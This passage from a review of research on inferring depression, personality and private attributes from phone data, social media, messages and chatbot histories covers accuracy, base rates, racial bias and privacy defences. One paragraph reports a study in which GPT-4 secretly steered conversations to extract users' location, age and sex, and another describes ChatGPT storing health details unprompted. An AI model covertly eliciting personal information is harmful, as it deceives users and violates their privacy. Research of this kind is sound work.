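| A year left out of the training data | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Training before the pandemic and testing during it, or the reverse | 0.52 | 0.53 |
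| Returning students, in a different year | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The algorithm that did best on familiar students did no better than chance in the other tests, as one would expect if it had learned to recognise those students. The last row is perhaps the most discouraging for an app meant to follow someone for years, since a model trained on a group of students in one year was of little use for the same students in another. Their lives had changed in the meantime, and for some the pandemic had begun. Daily step counts in 2020 and 2021 were almost half those of earlier years.

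*OAK-Mind*, a November 2026 paper that applies language models to sensor data, still describes generalisation as a challenge. *PULSE* (2026) cites a study in which general models inferred mood poorly across countries, while personalised models trained within one country did much better. That result is hard to interpret without knowing how well guessing each person's average mood would have done. The personalised models in Colorado also looked good until the researchers made that comparison.

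### Patients and repeated questionnaires

Most of these participants were students with mild symptoms or none. Patients with diagnosed depression have more severe symptoms, which might be easier to detect. In *Predicting and Monitoring Symptoms in Patients Diagnosed With Depression Using Smartphone Data*, Ikäheimonen, Luong and colleagues (2024) followed Finnish outpatients and healthy volunteers for up to a year and had them complete a PHQ-9 every two weeks. They analysed 63 patients and 20 volunteers, and put all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set.

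After correction for the number of tests, none of the 401 phone features differed significantly between patients and volunteers. Only 32 correlated with PHQ-9 scores, all weakly. A model using phone data alone predicted whether someone's score was 10 or higher with 66% accuracy, compared with 52% for always guessing the more common answer. This result is more credible than most because the model was tested on people whose data it had not been trained on.

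Adding the person's previous PHQ-9 score raised accuracy to 82%, the figure in the study's abstract. But in 699 of 818 cases (85%), people stayed on the same side of the cut-off from one questionnaire to the next, so repeating the last result would have done about as well as the model.

A second model predicted the changes themselves with 75% accuracy. Always predicting "no change" would have been 81% accurate in that test but would never have warned anyone, so accuracy is an unfair measure here. The model caught about 13 of the 17 cases in which someone crossed into depression, but about two-thirds of its warnings were false. Whether it is useful depends on what a warning leads to. A warning might justify sending another questionnaire, which takes little effort.

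Bipolar disorder may suit this kind of monitoring better because its episodes are more distinct. *Digital Markers for Passive Remote Monitoring of Bipolar Disorder* (2026) describes a year-long project in which outgoing calls, screen time and phone inactivity changed one to two weeks before depressive episodes. Only missed and unanswered calls helped to predict manic episodes, and the effects varied between measures and time windows.

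Reviews of clinical studies have found few that could settle the matter. *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning* (Shen, 2025) covers 42 studies, most of them using wrist-worn devices, of people with diagnosed disorders. The median study had about 60 participants, 45% of the studies monitored people for less than a week, and only one tested its model on outside data. The highest accuracies in the review, such as 92% for detecting anxiety, are therefore weak evidence. The phone studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed had a median of 52 participants but ran longer, for a median of eight weeks.

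*Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring* (2025) looked for studies that followed people with diagnosed depression for at least 12 weeks. Only 9 of 12,997 articles qualified, and only one of those could distinguish states such as worsening, relapse and recovery. In *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions*, Alam, Haque and colleagues (2026) found that 47 clinical studies used such different devices, features and analyses that their results are hard to compare or reproduce. Missing data can also introduce bias. According to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* (2026), gaps in the records are more common in some social groups than in others, and published models rarely account for this.

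### Language models that explain the data

Some newer systems pass sensor data to a language model, which writes an explanation for the user. *Causal Stories from Sensor Traces* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether the data supported such explanations. Three small models, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-7B and GPT-5-nano, wrote 14,922 explanations for days when a student's activity, sleep or mood was well below that student's recent average. The days came from three sets of student data, including GLOBEM.

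The threshold was one standard deviation below the recent average. If a student's daily values follow a bell curve, about one day in six would fall below it, so many of these days may reflect only ordinary variation.

Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each explanation for 16 possible faults, such as naming a cause that the data didn't support or inferring a psychological state. When the prompt only asked what might have caused the unusual day, explanations had an average of 14% to 17% of the faults, or a little over two. The most common fault was naming an unsupported cause. The models usually described the data and the order of events correctly, then attributed the day to stress, fatigue or social withdrawal.

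A stricter prompt told the models to keep to the data, mention what was missing and separate observation from inference. It reduced the share of faults to 8–10%. The effect was largest for GPT-5-nano, whose faults fell by about 60%, and small for Qwen.

Giving the models more data helped only sometimes. In GLOBEM, adding call, screen, location and calendar data cut the share of faults from 16% to 13%. In StudentLife, a dataset that includes students' class schedules and assignment deadlines, more data made no difference. A model can attribute a bad night to a deadline in the calendar, whether or not the student was worried about it.

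The exact percentages depend on the judge. Two of the researchers rated 100 explanations by hand and agreed 75% of the time on whether an explanation had any fault, so people can apply the criteria fairly consistently. But the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with Claude. Models larger than the three in the audit may also behave differently.

An app's inference can be unfounded even when it is cautiously worded. Suppose Ines leaves her phone on her desk and spends the afternoon playing football. The app records hardly any steps and shows her a message that she "may be feeling stressed and withdrawing from others". Nothing in the data points to stress or withdrawal. Ines can dismiss the message because she remembers playing football, but she might believe it if it were about a day three weeks ago.

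## Private messages, phone contents and chatbot histories read by language models

The language models that explained students' bad days worked mostly from sensor readings. Other researchers have given such models the contents of people's phones and accounts, including private messages, photos, calendars and chatbot conversations. These contain far more detail about someone's life than step counts do, and their owners never expected strangers to read most of it.

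### Inference without training

Most of the systems covered so far needed labelled examples, and many also needed features researchers had defined in advance. A general language model needs neither, so anyone can paste in a person's texts and ask a question in ordinary language.

In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) measured how much a language model can infer about a writer from text. In one example, a commuter complains about waiting at a junction for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers commonly make this manoeuvre. It had learned the connection from general text, without being trained specifically to link traffic rules to home towns.

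The researchers collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users. They read each user's comments and noted what they could work out about eight attributes, such as age, income, location and relationship status, using a search engine for the harder cases. This took about 112 hours. They then gave nine language models the same comments with fixed instructions. GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' answer 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. Agreement was highest for sex (98%) and lowest for income (63%). The researchers estimated that the models cost 1/100 as much as human readers and took 1/240 of the time.

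The 85.5% covers only the attributes that a researcher had found in the comments and felt fairly sure about, roughly two of the eight per user. The researchers inferred these labels themselves, and nobody checked them with the users. A model can infer these attributes from comments about as well as a careful person with plenty of time, and cheaply enough that someone could do it to millions of people.

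All eight attributes were demographic; for psychological ones, the strongest result so far is on personality. *Assessing personality using zero shot generative AI scoring* (2026) used general models, not trained for the task, to score people's personality from their own words. According to the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind*, the study used stories and thoughts from more than 160 people, and the models' scores were often closer to people's self-ratings than the ratings of friends or family were. The scores also predicted emotions, stress and mental health diagnoses. But these participants had recorded their thoughts for researchers, much as the service-industry workers had written about their feelings, and ordinary messages may contain less evidence of these traits and states.

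General models can also combine different kinds of hints. Suppose that in one week Ines messages a friend that she can't face football, cancels two dinners in her calendar, photographs a kitchen full of takeaway boxes and asks a chatbot why she keeps waking at 4 a.m. Each item means little alone, and a word counter or a GPS feature would miss most of them. A model that reads all four can connect them and suggest that Ines is depressed, although they would fit equally well if she were moving house.

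### A month of teenagers' messages

Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, tested whether models could infer psychological states from private messages. Eighty American adolescents aged 12 to 18 donated 2.4 million Instagram direct messages, about a third of which they had written themselves. They came from a larger study that recruited through primary care and deliberately included many young people at raised risk of suicide. They also completed eight questionnaires about the past month, none of which measured depression itself.

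The researchers ran ten openly available language models on their own secure computers so that no message went to an outside company. This ruled out the strongest commercial models. They gave the models only messages from the 30 days before each questionnaire, to match the period the questions covered, so the study doesn't show what a model could do with several years of messages.

Ding and colleagues tried four ways of selecting and presenting the messages. The best one overall searched for conversational phrases, such as someone saying they were in bed but still awake, instead of the questionnaire's formal wording. The table gives this method's results, averaged over the ten models. Closeness is 100% for a perfect prediction and 0% for one as far off as the scale allows.

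| Questionnaire | Closeness | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Talking online about mental health | 82% | 0.38 |
| Discrimination on social media | 87% | 0.31 |
| Bad experiences with peers | 92% | 0.27 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83% | −0.14 |
| Belonging | 76% | Near zero or negative |
| Sleep disturbance from social media | 74% | Near zero or negative |
| Problematic internet use | 74% | Near zero or negative |
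| Support from friends | 69% | Near zero or negative |

The top three questionnaires ask about events that can happen in messages, such as an insult, a friend blocking someone or a conversation about self-harm. The models mainly had to find and count these events. Even so, the best correlation, 0.38, explains only about 14% of the variation, and with 80 participants the true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.17 and 0.55. That correlation is also for how often the adolescents talked about mental health, not how well they were.

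For the five other questionnaires, correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.06 across the two better ways of presenting messages. In a sample of 80, correlations between about −0.22 and 0.22 are consistent with no relationship, so the negative ones probably don't mean that the models' estimates were reversed. The models couldn't identify which adolescents felt that they belonged or that social media was harming their sleep.

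The closeness figures hide this failure. On the questionnaire about comparing oneself with others, closeness was 83%, although the predictions varied less than half as much as the real scores and ran slightly in the wrong direction. This invented example, on the same scale from 1 to 5, shows how that can happen:

| User | Actual score | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| Omar | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| Lena | 2.8 | 3.1 |
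| Ines | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Paul | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Ruth | 3.9 | 2.9 |

The predictions are wrong by 0.54 points on average, and the largest possible error is 4 points, so closeness is 1 − 0.54/4, or 86.5%. But the model gives its lowest score to Ruth, who compares herself with others the most, and its highest to Omar, who does so the least, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores is −0.97. Any method that guesses near the middle of a scale will get high closeness if most people score there. Such a method would not help an app find the one person in five who is struggling.

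### Support offered and support felt

To see where the models went wrong, Ding and colleagues examined 204 chains of reasoning that the models wrote before answering, half from the more accurate predictions and half from the less accurate ones. Software first replaced the quoted messages with short descriptions so that nobody had to read them. The same mistakes came up repeatedly, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

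In one case, a model found that friends had listened to a participant, replied kindly and offered practical help. It predicted a support score of 3.8 out of 4, but the participant scored 0. In another, a model discounted several supportive exchanges because they looked casual or because the participant was giving the support. It predicted 0, but the participant scored 3.2. A third model treated affectionate emojis and shared activities as proof of belonging and predicted the maximum score of 7 for someone who had scored 2.

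Ding and colleagues argue that messages can show that a friend offered support, but not that the recipient felt supported. Someone may also receive many kind messages because they are doing badly. Using conversational phrases to search for relevant messages raised closeness for seven of the eight questionnaires but lowered it for support, from 73% to 69%, perhaps because the models found more kind messages and wrongly concluded that the person felt supported.

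The belonging questionnaire supports this argument better than the support questionnaire does. The belonging questions are about feelings, such as being close to people on social media. Most of the support questions are about how often a friend or follower posted or messaged to help or listen, which is nearly a count of events, though participants still had to judge whether a friend was "really trying" to help. Some of the support may also have come through public comments or other apps, which the models had no access to. More data would help with that, but it wouldn't reveal feelings that participants never expressed.

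The models also treated missing evidence as a reason to give a low score. When one found no message linking a participant's anxiety to social media, it predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but the real score was 3.33 out of 4. The instructions allowed the models to answer that the evidence was insufficient, yet some gave a low score even when their reasoning mentioned that evidence was missing.

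The questionnaire answers may sometimes have been less accurate than the model's predictions. One participant answered "never" to all four questions about discussing mental health, for a score of 0, while a model predicted 3.5 out of 4. Ding and colleagues say the model confused the participant's difficulties with those of friends. However, one of the questions was about conversations on friends' difficulties, and the model had found messages in which the participant replied to friends who confided in them. If the model read those messages correctly, the participant's answer to that question was wrong. People are the best source on their own feelings, but their messages may be a more accurate record than their memory of what they talked about last month.

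Ding and colleagues suggest that software should report what it observed, for example that friends offered help on several occasions, and then ask the person how that felt. They haven't tested such a system.

### What an app can learn from a phone

Instagram archives are hard to obtain, but many apps ask for access to photos, contacts, calendars and location, and users often agree. Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026) built a research app, Priva-See, to show what a company could do with this access (*Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*). The app passed the data to openly available language models, which generated guesses about the phone's owner. It used at most ten photos and only the current location, and the researchers deleted the data afterwards.

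Researchers paid 465 American adults to install the app. Each participant rated the accuracy of five inferences. Participants rated 48.8% of the inferences accurate, 16.7% somewhat accurate, 13.1% somewhat inaccurate and 17.8% extremely inaccurate. They placed the other 3.6% in the middle.

Most inferences were about matters such as location, finances and relationships. About 8.5% concerned medical conditions and 2.6% mental health. Only about 60 of some 2,300 inferences were therefore about mental health, too few to establish how well the app did on that subject. One participant rated as accurate an inference that they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder and were taking the drug Concerta. The app probably found such a specific detail in something like a calendar entry or a photo of a prescription, rather than detecting the disorder from the person's behaviour, though the source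 makes little difference to someone who wanted to keep the disorder private.

Participants can easily judge whether they take a particular drug, but their ratings are less informative when an inference is vague. About 24% of the inferences concerned "you or someone close to you", which is much easier to get right than a claim about the participant alone. If one person in ten has a condition and a participant counts nine people as close, the chance that at least one of the ten has it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The researchers could have checked for this by also showing participants inferences from a stranger's phone. If people rated many of those as accurate too, part of the 48.8% would reflect how general the statements were.

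Radway and colleagues compare their result with a study in which data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, were right about people's age group and gender 24.4% of the time. But the brokers had to answer a fixed question, whereas Priva-See picked the guesses it rated most likely to be accurate, specific and sensitive. A fair comparison would need both to answer the same questions. The researchers are probably right that a large company could do better than their app, since it would have more photos, more computing power and years of data.

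Income was the most common source of error. In about a third of the mistakes that participants described, the models had assumed the wrong financial situation, for example by giving someone the typical income of their neighbourhood. In another 12%, the models had attributed someone else's information to the participant. Priva-See inferred that one participant probably owned or rode a horse, but the rider in the photos was their daughter.

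Nearly 10% of the inferences were about a family member or a relationship, and 2.2% were about a child. None of these people had installed the app or consented. The same is true of the adolescents' friends, who wrote two-thirds of the messages in the Instagram archives.

People felt comfortable with 66% of the app's accurate inferences but only 27% of its extremely inaccurate ones. When an accurate inference bothered them, it was usually because the subject was sensitive.

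Before and after using the app, participants rated how comfortable they would be giving a social media company each type of data. Comfort fell for all four types, most for photos and least for contacts, which few people had wanted to share. It fell furthest among people who had seen accurate inferences that made them uncomfortable. About 52% said they would change how they grant permissions, 28% said they would not, and 13 people said they had become more willing to share.

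Participants stated these intentions within an hour of seeing the inferences. The study had no comparison group, and Radway and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have exaggerated their concern because they thought the researchers wanted it. Checking participants' phone settings a month later would show whether anyone had changed their behaviour.

### Conversations with chatbots

People tell chatbots things they would not post publicly. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that users mentioned diagnoses, trauma, money and relationship conflicts, often while using the chatbot for something unrelated. The company that runs the chatbot receives all of it and can use it for other purposes, such as advertising.

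Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, estimated how much a single mental health conversation with a chatbot reveals about a person. To avoid using real people's conversations, they simulated conversations based on 240 profiles from a large American health survey. Each profile had 21 attributes, including age, occupation, diagnoses and level of distress. They instructed one language model to play the person and keep personal information private unless the conversation led to it. A second model played the chatbot. A model with no access to the profile then read each conversation and made up to three guesses about each attribute.

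On average, it recovered 33% of a profile counting only first guesses, or 41% counting all three. It attempted about 9 of the 21 attributes per conversation, and its first guess on those was right 76.5% of the time. One of its three guesses was right 94.3% of the time, but this figure is inflated by attributes with few possible values. Distress, for instance, had only three levels, so three guesses would always include the right one. The first guess about distress was right 65% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing at random.

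As in the Instagram study, factual questions were easier than subjective ones. The first guess was right 95% of the time about the person's mental health conditions, but only 40% of the time about how often they got social or emotional support.

Mental health may be easier to infer from simulated conversations than from real ones. The simulated conversations revealed about as many attributes as transcripts of real counselling sessions, but not the same ones. They gave clues to how depressed the person was in 86% of cases, compared with 27% in the real sessions, and to the person's sex in 25%, compared with 86%. Wang, Keedy and colleagues conclude that they probably overestimated how much people reveal about their mental health. The simulated user's instructions also included its diagnosis and distress score, whereas many real people with depression have no diagnosis and would describe tiredness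 or trouble at work.

Studies of real chatbot histories report more modest results. Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026), in *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, collected more than 62,000 conversations from 668 ChatGPT users. According to Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, their model, trained for the task, predicted personality traits with up to 60% accuracy. How good this is depends on the number of categories, because guessing gets about 50% when people are sorted into high and low, but 33% when they are sorted into three equal groups.

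Sehgal (2026), in *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories*, compared the chats of 766 people with their scores on the PHQ-8, which is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts. People who scored 10 or more talked more about mental health, relationships and loneliness, and asked for support more often. Sehgal concludes that chat histories should not serve as clinical screening data. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (2026) found that, among 168 users, those who were anxious about close relationships depended more on ChatGPT and were more emotionally engaged with it. Group differences like these can be real and still be of little help in classifying one person, as with the longer phone sessions of depressed people in the German study.

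A chatbot can also steer a conversation to draw out personal information. Staab and colleagues had GPT-4 chat with simulated users while secretly trying to learn their location, age and sex, which the users were instructed not to reveal. Across 224 conversations, GPT-4 inferred location correctly 60% of the time and sex 68% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing sex at random. A company's chatbot could ask about sleep or loneliness just as casually, but nobody has shown how accurate the resulting inferences would be.

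### What ChatGPT remembers

Some chatbots already keep written notes about their users. ChatGPT's memory feature stores short statements from past conversations and uses them to personalise later answers. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined data that 80 people had requested from OpenAI and donated. The data held 2,050 memories from 65 of the participants.

Only 84 memories, or 4%, followed an explicit request to remember something. ChatGPT created the rest without one, which OpenAI's documentation allows if the information might be useful later. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember", "save" and "note that". Most participants came from Europe, and the search may have missed requests in other languages or phrasings, but it would need to have missed a great many to change the finding that ChatGPT created most memories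 without a request.

GPT-4o then classified the memories, and the researchers checked samples by hand. About 28% of the memories contained personal data as defined in European law, and 7% contained data from the law's specially protected categories, most often health. About a third of participants had health information in their memories. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT should not store such details unless the user asks.

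The study found psychological content in 52% of the memories. Most of this was less intimate than it sounds, because the researchers counted any wish, intention, belief, feeling or perception. Wishes and preferences made up 73% of the psychological memories, and feelings only 14%, or about 7% of all memories. One psychological memory recorded that a user feared failure, particularly when making big career decisions. Another recorded that a user thought their hair looked like a basket of bananas.

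Few of the memories were guesses about hidden feelings. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing what the user had written, 14% as following logically from it, and about 9% as having weak or no support. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana. The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is weaker evidence because it depends on how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history, and a long enough history contains most common words.

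The memories are therefore better evidence of what people disclose to ChatGPT than of how well it can infer their states. They also cover only a small part of the conversations, since fewer than one message in ten led to a memory. When Dash and colleagues trained other models to imitate the memory feature and applied them to all the messages, the share of memories with sensitive content rose from 28% to 32–35%, and the share with psychological content from 52% to 55–59%. OpenAI has changed ChatGPT's memory since the participants' conversations, so these percentages may no longer hold.

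### Defences

Removing names, places and dates from a text gives its author only partial protection. Staab and colleagues ran their Reddit comments through a commercial tool that removes these details, then tested GPT-4 again. Its accuracy on location fell from 86% to 55%. The tool worked best when someone had stated a fact outright, cutting accuracy on the easiest cases from 85% to 44%. On the hardest cases, accuracy fell only from 69% to 62%, because clues like "hook turn" contain no name or place to delete. Signs of psychological states would probably be even harder to remove, since someone's mood may show in the whole tone of a conversation.

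Attribution Shield, a tool from Dash and colleagues, warns users when a message they are about to send to a chatbot contains sensitive information, and suggests a more general version. For example, it would suggest replacing "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" with a question about strategies for quitting. The chatbot can still give useful advice, but the message no longer states that the user smokes cannabis.

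The researchers tested the rewritten versions of about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that at least 94% of them revealed less about the user than the originals did, and human checkers agreed. The checkers also found that about nine in ten of the answers were as useful as before. This is encouraging for single questions, but a message can reveal less than the original and still reveal a lot. Someone who asks twenty general questions about quitting cannabis over a month has more or less revealed that they smoke it. The study didn't test whether a model could still work out the facts from a whole history of rewritten questions, which is the more realistic threat. Some questions, such as whether a particular set of symptoms could be diabetes, also need the personal details. And the tool has to read every message, so it protects people only if it runs on their own device or on a server they trust.

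Radway and colleagues instead propose changes to phones. When an app asks for access to photos or location, the phone would warn the user what the app could infer, such as where they live and work. It would also point out sensitive new items, such as a photo of a medical bill, and list which photos an app had opened. Android doesn't currently require apps to give a reason on the request screen. iPhones do, but developers tend to mention only the benefits.

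The researchers haven't tested these warnings. Their participants became less willing to share after seeing inferences about their own lives, which are much more striking than a standard sentence on a permission screen. People who see the same warning every time they install an app may soon stop reading it. A phone could instead run a small model on the owner's data and show its inferences before the owner decides whether to share the data, which would be closer to what the study did.

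Warnings would also reach only the person holding the phone. If Ines refuses to share her photos and contacts with an app but Lena shares hers, the app may still get Ines's number, pictures of her and the dates of their dinners.

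## What a prediction means for one person

Correlations and AUCs describe how well a model does across a group, but someone flagged by an app wants to know how likely they are to have the condition. This probability is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition. It depends on the model and on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group being tested.

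### From accuracy to a probability

Suppose an app checks N people, and a share p of them have depression. The app correctly flags N × p × sensitivity people. The other N × (1 − p) people don't have depression, and the app wrongly flags a share of them equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the correct flags by all the flags cancels N and gives

positive predictive value = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity))

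The model that predicted depression diagnoses from Facebook posts had an AUC of 0.69. Converting that to a sensitivity and a specificity requires an assumption, usually that the scores of depressed and non-depressed people follow two bell curves of equal width. An AUC of 0.69 then puts the centres of the curves about 0.70 standard deviations apart. A cut-off halfway between them correctly classifies about 64% of each group, so sensitivity and specificity are both about 0.64. The table shows the expected results when the app checks 1,000 people, with a much better model for comparison.

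| Sensitivity and specificity | Base rate | Correct flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 each | 10% | 64 | 324 | 16% |
| 0.64 each | 1% | 6 | 356 | 2% |
| 0.90 each | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 0.90 each | 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

If Ines is one of the 1,000 people in the first row, her chance of being depressed is 10% before the app checks her. It rises to 16% if the app flags her and falls to 6% if it doesn't. A flag is still about five times as likely to be wrong as right.

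With a stricter cut-off that only 5% of non-depressed people reach, the app's false flags drop from 324 to 45. But it then finds only 17 of the 100 depressed people, and almost three-quarters of its flags are still wrong.

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A flag multiplies the odds that someone has the condition by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), which is about 1.8 for the weaker model and 9 for the better one. With a base rate of 10%, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a flag from the better model makes them even. With a base rate of 1%, they start at 1 to 99, and the same flag makes them only 1 to 11.

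### What happens after the flag

Whether 16% is good enough depends on what the flag is used for. Suppose all 388 flagged people fill in a PHQ-9 offered by the app. With the questionnaire's usual accuracy of 85% in both groups, 54 of the 64 depressed people and 49 of the 324 others would score 10 or more. A doctor would then see 103 people, just over half of them depressed. This is optimistic because it assumes that the app and the questionnaire make unrelated mistakes. Both might well misclassify someone who is stressed but not depressed. But a false flag does little harm, since it leads to a few minutes with a questionnaire, which anyone can decline.

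Giving the questionnaire to all 1,000 people would find 85 of the 100 depressed people instead of 54, but would also raise 135 false alarms. So the model is worth having only if asking everyone is impractical, for example because a clinic has too few staff to contact all its patients.

If an employer rejects the 388 flagged people, it turns away 324 who are not depressed and still hires 36 who are. Nothing corrects these mistakes, because a rejected applicant gets no questionnaire and may never learn the reason. The flag is right about the other 64 rejected applicants, but it doesn't show that they would do the job badly.

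Emergencies are rare, so if police were sent to check on everyone predicted to be at risk of suicide, most visits would be pointless. If 1% of people were in danger, there would be 11 pointless visits for every justified one, even with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90, which is far better than independent tests have found for predictions from posts. Some people would accept that to save a life. But if only one person in 1,000 were in danger, the ratio would be 111 to one, and even a justified visit might not help.

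Advertisers can profit from even the weaker model, because they need only better results on average. Suppose showing an advert to a million people costs $12,000. One in a hundred depressed people who see it buys the product, which brings in $10, and nobody else buys it. Showing the advert to a million random people reaches 100,000 depressed people and brings in $10,000, a loss of $2,000. Showing it to a million people flagged by the model reaches 165,000 depressed people and brings in $16,500, a profit of $4,500. About 835,000 of the flags are wrong, but each wrong flag costs the advertiser only 1.2 cents.

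### Black and White Americans

The calculations above assume that the model is equally accurate for everyone. Rai, Stade and colleagues tested this on Facebook posts in *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (2024). From 2,179 Americans who had shared their posts and completed the PHQ-9, they chose 868, half of them Black and half White, with the two groups matched on age and gender. They trained separate models on each group's posts, using similar amounts of data, and tested each model on people from both groups who were not in its training data. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual PHQ-9 scores.

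| Training data | Tested on White users | Tested on Black users |
|---|---|---|
| White users' posts | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black users' posts | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The model trained on White users explained about 15% of the variation in depression scores among White users and less than 2% among Black users. Training on Black users' posts did not improve the results for Black users, so adding more Black people to a mostly White dataset may not fix the problem. With 434 people in each group, each correlation could be off by almost 0.1 either way. The gap between the White-trained model's correlations, 0.39 for White users and 0.13 for Black users, is too large to be chance, but a gap between 0.20 and 0.13 could be. A version using a neural language model did worse in all four combinations of training and test group.

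Use of "I", "me" and "my", the best-known marker of depression in language, also rose with the severity of depression among White users but not among Black users. Black users used these words more often overall, and their use varied from person to person about as much as White users' did, so a lack of variation doesn't explain the result. Five groups of words about negative feelings, including worthlessness and self-criticism, were associated with severity only among White users.

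Rai suggested to Penn Today that models might need more data to learn the patterns in Black users' language, or that stigma might keep Black users from showing signs of depression on social media. In a published reply, *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, De Freitas (2024) argued for a version of the second explanation, that people who face prejudice may keep their distress for private conversations because posts are public. Private conversations also give a model more context. De Freitas added that newer language models, trained on far more varied text, might understand Black users' posts better. Both ideas are plausible, but the reply presents no new data on them. Running a current model on the private messages of a similar matched sample would test both.

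The Facebook study with the AUC of 0.69 complicates matters because 70% of its participants were Black. Its model might have detected signs of depression that Rai and colleagues' models missed, or it might have relied more on mentions of hospitals.

An app's published accuracy is an average, which can mislead an individual user. An average based on Rai and colleagues' sample would understate the model's value for White users and hide that a flag means very little for Black users. Errors can also differ by gender. In-Mind's *Diagnosed by AI*, an overview for general readers, cites research in which models wrongly labelled women as having an eating disorder more often than they did men.

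### Another platform

An app's users may also write on a different platform from the people in its training data. Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) found in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* that depression models lost substantial accuracy when trained on one platform and tested on another. They also found misleading patterns in the data that can make a model look better than it is.

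A model can perform much worse on other users of the same platform. Nguyen, Yates and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection by Leveraging Clinical Questionnaires*, trained a neural network to distinguish members of Reddit's depression forum from members of a general forum, and it reached an AUC of 0.98. They then tested it on other Reddit users, who were labeled by their own statements about a diagnosis and whose posts in mental health forums had been removed. The AUC fell to 0.66, presumably because the network had relied partly on the kind of talk found in the depression forum.

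Nguyen and colleagues also built a more restricted model that judged users only by signs of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, such as poor sleep or fatigue. It did worse on the original data, with an AUC of 0.92, but reached 0.78 on the second dataset. On a third dataset, the two models were about equal. Restricting a model to symptoms therefore seems to help when the original data contain strong but misleading clues.

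A model's confidence scores can also be far off when it is used on a platform it wasn't trained on. In *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, the four classifiers were right about 41% to 47% of the time on Twitter, and the gap between their confidence and their accuracy averaged 50 to 54 percentage points. If nearly all of that gap was overconfidence, as seems likely, their average confidence was about 95%. A user who saw "95% likely: depression" would have no way of knowing that the classifier was right less than half the time.

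Pall and Sameer Yadav tried two remedies with a small number of labelled posts from each new platform. Scaling down the confidence scores removed 88% of the confidence error but left the ranking of posts as poor as before. Training the models further on the same posts, 625 from Reddit and 286 from Twitter, raised the average AUC by 0.216. This is a large gain for little data, but part of it may have come from learning a new labelling rule. The original posts had mental health labels, while the new ones had emotion labels that the researchers converted, for example by counting anger as stress. This change in labels may also explain some of the accuracy the models lost on the new platforms.

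*StressRoBERTa* (2025) describes a more favourable result. A model trained on Reddit posts about depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress reached an F1 score of 0.82 on detecting stress in tweets.

Liu, Giorgi and colleagues (2022), in *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization*, compared Facebook posts and text messages from the same 120 people, so differences between groups of people could not explain a gap in accuracy. A model trained on other people's Facebook posts predicted their PHQ-9 scores with a correlation of 0.36 from their posts and 0.29 from their texts. The difference was not statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues concluded that Facebook models could be used on text messages. But with 120 people, the true correlation for texts could be anywhere from about 0.12 to 0.45. A second model's correlation fell from 0.25 to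 0.08, and that drop wasn't significant either. The study is too small to show that the models work as well on texts as on Facebook posts. Participants had also written far fewer words in texts than on Facebook, so any loss of accuracy might come from having less text.

### A few years later

Depression comes and goes, but many datasets label a person permanently. In *Then and Now*, Harrigian and Dredze (2022) gathered tweets up to 2021 from a widely used collection of Twitter users, some of whom had announced a depression diagnosis by 2015. A model trained and tested on tweets from 2012 to 2015 had an AUC of 0.71, while models trained and tested on later periods had AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68.

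The old model did as well on the later tweets as the models trained on them, so changes in language were probably not the main problem. The labels had become outdated. An annotator who read up to 30 tweets per person from each period saw at least some evidence of depression in 76% of the depressed group in the first period, 45% in the second and 39% in the third. The annotator also noticed that this group tended to share a lot about sex, drugs and family quarrels. A model can keep a fairly steady AUC by recognising people who are open about their lives, even after many of them have recovered. If Ruth recovers but keeps posting the same way, such a model may keep flagging her.

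Language can change abruptly as well. In *The Problem of Semantic Shift in Longitudinal Monitoring of Social Media*, also from 2022, Harrigian and Dredze show that use of the word "suicide" surged in August 2019 because people were discussing the death of the financier Jeffrey Epstein. In March 2020, "panic", "isolated" and "vulnerable" mostly referred to the pandemic. Including a few such words noticeably changed the estimated trend in depression. Models with and without them did equally well on older data, so testing only on past posts would not reveal the problem. Choosing words whose meaning had stayed stable raised the F1 score on one small Twitter dataset from 0.66 to 0.72 but made little difference on Reddit.

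### Doctors, friends and other readers

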